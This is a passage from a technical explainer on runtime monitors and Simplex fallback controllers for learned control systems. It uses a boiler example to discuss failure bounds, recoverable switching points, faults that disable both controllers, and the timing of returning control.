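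The calibration runs contained the same kinds of weather as the test, though. For a tolerance δ and k recorded failures of the camera system, the chance of missing a failure is at most

δ + 1/(k + 1) + TV

The total variation distance (TV) measures, from 0 to 1, how much the failures in service differ from those in calibration. With δ = 0.05, 49 recorded failures and no change in conditions, the bound is 7 per cent. If TV is 0.3, the bound rises to 37 per cent. Nobody can calculate TV for a fault that hasn't happened yet. The method also needs recorded failures, at least 10 for a useful monitor with a tolerance of 10 per cent and at least 100 if the tolerance is 1 per cent.

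### What the fallback has to withstand

A Simplex architecture combines an unverified main controller, a verified fallback and a program that switches between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy every limit, from recoverable ones, from which the fallback can keep the plant safe. The program has to switch to the fallback while the plant is still in a recoverable state, and some admissible states are not recoverable.

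In the boiler's pump fault, suppose the fallback needs five seconds to cut the fuel. The steam passes its limit of 3,900 kJ/kg after about 16 seconds, so the handover has to come within about 11 seconds, when the steam is at 3,851. Between 3,851 and 3,900, the boiler is still within its limit, but the fallback can't act in time to keep it there. A common precaution is to subtract a margin for how far the state can move in one time step. With a decision every second and a maximum rise of 12 kJ/kg per second, this moves the switching point to 3,839. A more severe pump fault would heat the steam faster, so the switch would have to come even earlier.

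#### Faults that disable both controllers

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects a plant only from faults in the main controller. A broken pump or a drifting meter can cause both the main controller and the fallback to fail. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that shared sensing, model or timing failures can invalidate both the check on a command and the fallback. The table compares three possible fallbacks for the boiler, all starting from 6 kg/s of fuel and 102 kg/s of water.

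| Fault | Pump loop holds metered water at 102 kg/s | Controller cuts fuel when steam is too hot | Separate valve shuts off all fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pump, 80 kg/s at most | Fails (4,461 kJ/kg) | Works if fast enough | Works if fast enough |
| Water meter reads 10 per cent high | Fails (3,998) | Works if fast enough | Works if fast enough |
| Split pipe, 22 kg/s lost | Fails (4,461) | Works if fast enough | Works if fast enough |
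| Main fuel valve stuck open at 9.5 kg/s | Fails (5,277) | Fails | Works if fast enough |

The pump loop fails all four tests, although engineers might naturally choose it because it is simple and familiar. Shutting off the fuel passes all four but stops the power station. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that using different algorithms or sensors reduces the number of failures that two controllers share. A fallback can still easily depend on the learned controller. In the accelerator controller, the fallback is extremum seeking, which starts from the magnet settings that the learned controller recommends, so a bad recommendation gives it a bad start.

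The main controller may also have to change its normal behaviour to keep the fallback usable. Sinha and colleagues simulated a drone that had to cross a road, and to land if its camera failed. When the controller planned the landing only after the camera had failed, the drone landed on the road. Another version, which kept a safe landing plan ready at every step, slowed down before the road and crossed once it could reach the far side. Similarly, the boiler's main controller might avoid loads near 224 megawatts, where the fallback would have almost no room to act.

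#### Returning control to the learned controller

Returning control to the learned controller too soon can make the steam overheat again. Suppose the pump is stuck at 80 kg/s and the fallback cuts the fuel to 4.8 kg/s, bringing the steam down to 3,786. The Mahalanobis distance for these two flows is only 1.3, so the monitor classifies the boiler as normal because of the fallback's fuel cut, although the pump is still stuck. If the monitor then returns control, the learned controller raises the fuel to meet demand, the steam overheats and the monitor switches to the fallback again.

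*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in which controls toggle rapidly near a safety boundary and wear out the actuators. One established remedy is to set a minimum time between switches so that the plant can settle. Jäger and colleagues also let the monitor choose among several fallbacks, each with its own region of recoverable states, and tested this on a real mobile robot. Neither measure would detect the weak pump. Before returning control, the boiler's operators should check the suspected part directly, for example by raising the pump speed while the fuel is still low and seeing whether the water flow increases. The method that Sinha and colleagues used on the aircraft avoids the problem by never allowing a return to normal operation after a fault.
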